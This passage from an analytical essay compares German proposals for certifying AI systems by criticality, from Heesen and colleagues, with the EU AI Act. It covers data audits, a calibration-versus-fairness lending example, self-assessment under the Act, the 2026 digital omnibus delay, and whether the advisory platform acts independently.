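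Examiners would look at the data and at records of where they came from. They can test three of the six minimum criteria this way: transparency, non-discrimination and privacy. Heesen and colleagues turn these into five questions:

- Can an outsider trace the basis of the data?
- Are the data valid?
- Are they free of discriminatory information and classifications?
- Did the maker collect and process only what the purpose required?
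- Did the maker anonymise or pseudonymise the data where possible?

The company keeps the records for later retests. In the ethics guide's hiring example, an alert examiner would see from the records that the data came from the company's own past hires and ask how many of them were women. An examiner who asked only the third question might miss the problem if the developer had deleted the gender column but left the career breaks in.

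The authors acknowledge in a footnote that data cannot be the only basis for certification, because developers can build a bad system from excellent data or, with suitable preparation, an acceptable one from mediocre data.

### Costs, missing standards and vague criteria

The fixed costs of certification burden a start-up more than a large company. In April 2020 Heesen and colleagues also conceded that uncertified products might be cheaper, reach the market sooner and still be good. To address these concerns, the white paper proposes requiring certification only at higher criticality, testing more lightly where less is at stake, and reusing earlier results. In some retests, benchmarks supplied by the manufacturer might be enough. That would cut costs, but it would make an independent check partly dependent on the company being tested. Without an estimate of what a test would cost, it is impossible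 to say whether these savings would be enough for a small firm.

An even more basic problem was that in November 2020 hardly any standards were specific enough to certify an AI system against. Existing test bodies also often lacked expertise and tools, and terabytes of program code are too much to review by hand. That same autumn, Beining (2020) noted in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?* that technical standards for AI may go out of date very quickly, and that it is hard to define and check requirements for systems that work with probabilities.

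Heesen and colleagues want research institutes to help develop the tools, train examiners and take part in difficult tests. This is reasonable, since the institutes have the expertise, but it also serves some of the authors' interests. Stefan Wrobel, who led the paper with Heesen and Müller-Quade, heads Fraunhofer IAIS, which was already developing such test methods.

Better tools will not help much if the criteria are vague. One test question is whether the system acts fairly and without discrimination, which an examiner cannot answer with a measurement. The next questions are more specific. One is whether predictions are "well calibrated", meaning that if software gives a group of people a 30% risk of default, about 30% of them should default.

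Even a precise test may not settle whether a system is fair. Suppose a lender's software gives every applicant a default risk of either 10% or 50%, and the lender rejects everyone at 50%. Of 100 applicants in group A, 20 get the high score. Of 100 in group B, 60 do. The scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that in both groups the share of applicants who would default matches the score. In group A the lender rejects 10 of the 82 people who would have repaid, or 12%. In group B it rejects 30 of 66, or 45%. The software passes the calibration test, but a reliable borrower in group B is almost four times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. Whether that is fair is a political and ethical decision that an examiner has no authority to make.

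The thresholds between the rows are also undefined. The white paper leaves regulators to set them after a public debate and research on more cases. A year later, Heesen and colleagues still considered fixed levels possible only to a very limited extent, because nobody could measure the potential harm to society well enough. A company therefore cannot tell from the papers which row its product belongs in unless the product is one of the examples.

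### General-purpose models and agents

The three papers appeared before general-purpose AI models came into wide use, and the 2021 paper focuses on systems that make or prepare decisions. A scheme that rates individual uses of AI is hard to apply when a company releases a model that can summarise a novel, write software or rank job applicants.

It helps that, under one of the 2021 rules, whoever combines two or more AI systems creates a new system that needs its own assessment. By the same reasoning, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into recruitment software has made a product with a known use, which examiners can place in the table. The firm may know little about the model's training data, so the model's maker would have to supply the records. Heesen and colleagues come close to this in a footnote, where they say AI components should come with a specification for their use in a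 larger system. Updates would remain expensive, because one change to the model could require new tests of every product built on it.

The scheme works less well when there is no such product. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five has set up in a minute a hiring system that nobody has assessed. Certifying a finished recruitment product would not cover this case, but a regulator could put a duty on the employer or require the model's maker to restrict such uses.

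The rule about combinations is hard to apply to agents, which plan their own steps and operate other software. An agent that chooses its tools as it works could create a new system several times in an afternoon. It would be more practical to certify the agent for a fixed set of tools, data and permissions, and to treat any extension as a new use. One of the four optional criteria, marking and limiting what the system can do, would then have to become compulsory. It already includes calling for human help in legally or ethically difficult situations. Detlef Houdeau of Infineon, interviewed for the 2021 paper, demanded an emergency stop for every AI system. This would also help, but it could not undo a payment that an agent had already made.

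Heesen and colleagues leave a larger gap by expressly excluding illegal and military uses from their assessment of criticality. This matters little for a spam filter, but a general-purpose model can help with fraud as readily as with accounting. An examiner who followed the 2021 paper would not have to test for deliberate misuse.

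## How the proposals compare with German and EU law

Heesen's group wrote its papers on certification and criticality while the European Union was working on the AI Act, its first general law on AI. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Both the papers and the Act call for stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, but the Act leaves much more of the checking to the companies that make the systems.

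### From two levels of risk to four

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper that divided AI applications into high-risk ones and all others. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment before sale, with requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For other applications, companies could apply for a voluntary label.

The German government replied on 29 June. Heesen and her co-authors recount that it wanted more than two levels, based on the possible harm and the context of use. It wanted high-risk systems to be objectively assessed before release and after any substantial change, and thought repeat tests made sense for systems that keep learning. It also wanted labels to expire, and enforceable penalties for companies that misused them.

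The European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 had four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use appeared on a list covering areas such as education, employment, essential services and policing. In their 2021 paper on criticality, Heesen and colleagues supported the risk-based approach but objected to the fixed list because they wanted each system assessed in its context. The draft already included some of their criteria, such as the number of users and whether a result was reversible. They wanted to add the rest, along with complaint channels and clearer liability rules.

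The final law kept the list of high-risk systems but added an exception. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as sorting applications by school level, and does not materially influence a decision. Systems that evaluate people's personal characteristics never qualify. The provider, defined in the Act as the company that sells a system under its own name, decides whether the exception applies, but the authorities can overrule it.

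This brings in some of the proposed case-by-case assessment, but only for systems already on the list. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk. An equally harmful use that is not listed stays outside the high-risk class until the EU extends the list.

### Who checks the system

| Use | Certification paper, 2020 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating university places | An accredited outside body | The provider |
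| Credit scoring | A public authority, if the firm has great market power | The provider, whatever its market power |
| Remote biometric identification | Possibly a restriction or ban | A partial ban on live police use; otherwise the provider or an outside body |
| Self-driving cars | Official approval | Existing vehicle approval, largely outside the Act |

For listed uses other than biometrics, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider check its own quality management and documentation against the legal requirements and declare that the system conforms. Heesen and her co-authors would call this a compulsory check by the maker. That is the second row of their seven-row table, and they had no example for it.

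Self-assessment costs small firms less and avoids relying on test bodies, which the authors themselves said lacked expertise and tools. Authorities can also inspect systems later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a fine comes after the harm, and an applicant who has lost a university place may never learn that the software was at fault.

Heesen and her co-authors cited Malta's voluntary scheme as an example of outside certification. A company submits a blueprint of its system's purpose, functions and limits. Approved auditors check that the system works as described and that a human can intervene if the system malfunctions. A state authority then decides whether to grant the certificate.

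The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it does not cover allocation software that ranks school leavers by a fixed formula, even though a mistake in the formula could do just as much damage. According to datenrecht.ch, the draft guidelines do not count plagiarism checks on submitted coursework as high-risk. Neither they nor the certification paper makes an exception for universities that use the results to revoke degrees.

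For credit scoring, the draft guidelines cover both judging a person's creditworthiness and calculating the score, including when the score determines access to housing or electricity. EU data protection law adds a safeguard. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee's signature therefore does not automatically make the result a human decision. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, a system used for promotions or dismissals remains high-risk if a manager formally decides but mainly follows its output. The ruling and the guidelines both address Heesen's concern that people often leave the whole decision to the system.

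The AI Act's rules are strictest for biometric identification. The Act bans police from using live remote identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Comparing recorded stadium footage with photographs to find troublemakers is legal but classed as high-risk. DIHK's *How does the AI Act regulate AI systems with different risk profiles?*, an overview from the German chambers of commerce, describes the ban too broadly when it lists remote identification among the banned uses.

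Biometrics is also the only area on the list where a provider may need an outside examiner. The provider can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to support the law. Better standards will therefore mean fewer outside checks, whereas Heesen and her co-authors wanted standards to give outsiders something to test against. For systems used by police and migration authorities, a supervisory authority acts as the examiner, which comes closest to the paper's idea of certification by the state.

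The Act also covers a case that the certification scheme handles poorly, in which a manager pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot. DIHK explains that a general chatbot becomes a high-risk system when someone uses it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. An authority could enforce those duties only if it found out what the manager had done.

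### Retesting, disclosure and the register

Heesen and her co-authors wanted systems that keep learning to undergo periodic tests, as cars do. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A lender's software could therefore retrain itself every month for years without a new assessment if the provider had described the retraining in advance. The provider must still monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Only certificates from outside examiners expire, and those for listed uses last at most four years. The Act thus requires less periodic testing than the certification paper and the German government's 2020 position called for.

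The certification paper's minimum criteria require that people know when they are using an AI system or when one affects them. The Act requires providers to make it clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make or prepare decisions about people to tell those people. Neither duty covers a shop's software that lowers the priority of a customer's complaint without the customer knowing. The paper also allows fewer exceptions. It accepts that public safety or trade secrets may justify hiding how a system works, but suggests disclosing that the system is in use. The Act exempts some systems for detecting crime from disclosure altogether.

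The ethics guide's proposal for a central AI register has a counterpart in the EU database. Providers must enter their listed high-risk systems in it, along with systems for which they claim the exception. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies do not have to. A job applicant rejected by a private company could look up a recruitment product but could not find out from the database whether the company had used it. Entries on policing and migration are in a non-public section.

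### What applies in late 2026

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment called the digital omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

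The deadline for listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring is now 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment keeps the risk-based approach, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

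The postponement means that the two disclosure duties start at different times. Since August 2026, it has had to be clear to job applicants when they are chatting with a machine. Starting in December 2027, employers must also tell applicants when software has ranked their applications.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes, including new bans, a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office and a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The broader legal basis eases the conflict between privacy and bias testing in the ethics guide's hiring example.

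Late standards were a main reason the law was delayed. The Commission had originally asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The certification paper had described a similar shortage of usable standards nearly six years before the delay.

Germany also needs a national law to name the authorities that enforce the Act. The bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026 gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, and puts banks' AI systems under the financial regulator BaFin. This fits the government's preference in 2020 for using existing bodies. Heesen and her co-authors had proposed that a public authority certify credit scoring. The bill instead gives a public authority the power to supervise some credit scoring and intervene when needed.

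### What influence can be shown

The papers borrowed from policy. Heesen and her co-authors adapt the Data Ethics Commission's criticality levels. They also cite the government's 2020 reply for Europe-wide recognition of quality seals and penalties for misuse, and the European Commission's white paper for the biometric example. The government cannot have taken the idea of more than two risk levels from the certification paper, because it asked for them five months before that paper appeared.

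Several later rules resemble the group's proposals. In November 2021 the group wanted assessments to take more account of people's control over a system, a point that acatech stressed in its press release. The final Act's criteria for extending the high-risk list include how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it, neither of which the April 2021 draft mentioned. The Act also gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority, which the draft lacked. The Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI agents working on one decision as a single system, much as the 2021 paper treats combined systems as a new one. But many organisations pressed for changes during three years of negotiation, so these similarities do not show who brought the changes about.

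The group's most distinctive proposals are missing from the Act, which has no seven-step scale, no compulsory outside certification for university admissions and no special treatment of credit agencies with great market power. If the papers had strongly influenced the law, it should contain some trace of these proposals.

The best-documented effect on policy concerns the platform's own role. According to *Normungsroadmap KI*, the German roadmap for AI standards, the platform became the central forum for dialogue on AI between research, business, society and politics. It also took on the job of regularly monitoring how the government carries out its AI strategy. The government evidently found the platform useful, but this does not show that the government adopted any of its ideas on certification.

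Some contributors to the papers also had ties to parliament or a federal agency. Grunwald still headed parliament's technology assessment office when he gave an interview for the 2021 paper. Wrobel and Maximilian Poretschkin, who co-wrote the certification paper, work at Fraunhofer IAIS, which ran a testing project with the Federal Office for Information Security. The project's results were meant to feed into standards. This is a more plausible route to influence than the white papers, although any influence would be due to the project rather than the papers.

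### Advice or legitimacy

Supporters of such platforms argue that governments need a place where researchers, companies and others can discuss a technology before rules are fixed. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2022* describes this exchange in its foreword as the basis for getting research into practice. In the platform's 2025 progress report, research minister Dorothee Bär credits the platform with assessing AI developments ethically and questioning them where necessary.

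The papers are better evidence for this view than the forewords. They criticise the list at the centre of the Commission's draft, propose stricter checks than the EU eventually adopted, and include Dabrock's doubts about their approach.

The same forewords support the opposite view, that the platform lends legitimacy to a strategy the government has already chosen. The 2022 foreword says that looking at all sides of AI should strengthen acceptance, which treats acceptance as the goal of the discussion rather than one possible outcome. Bär begins with her aim of making Germany a top technology country again and turns to ethics only after setting out the economic targets. The certification paper ends with the aim of avoiding overregulation, enabling innovation and bringing AI into use. The government's reply to the Commission had also warned against overregulation that would hold back innovation.

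The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar criticism of the Commission's expert group, whose guidelines the ethics guide draws on. He had been a member, and in April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* of "ethics washing", complaining that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. His complaint about numbers does not apply to Heesen's sub-group, where academics were a large majority, but the concern about who sets the agenda does, because the research ministry has a role in the steering committee.

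Both views can be partly right. The authors could and did disagree about how to regulate AI, but they worked within a strategy based on the assumption that AI would be used more widely. Advice to give up one of the strategy's main aims would be stronger evidence of independence, but neither the certification paper nor the criticality paper contains such advice.
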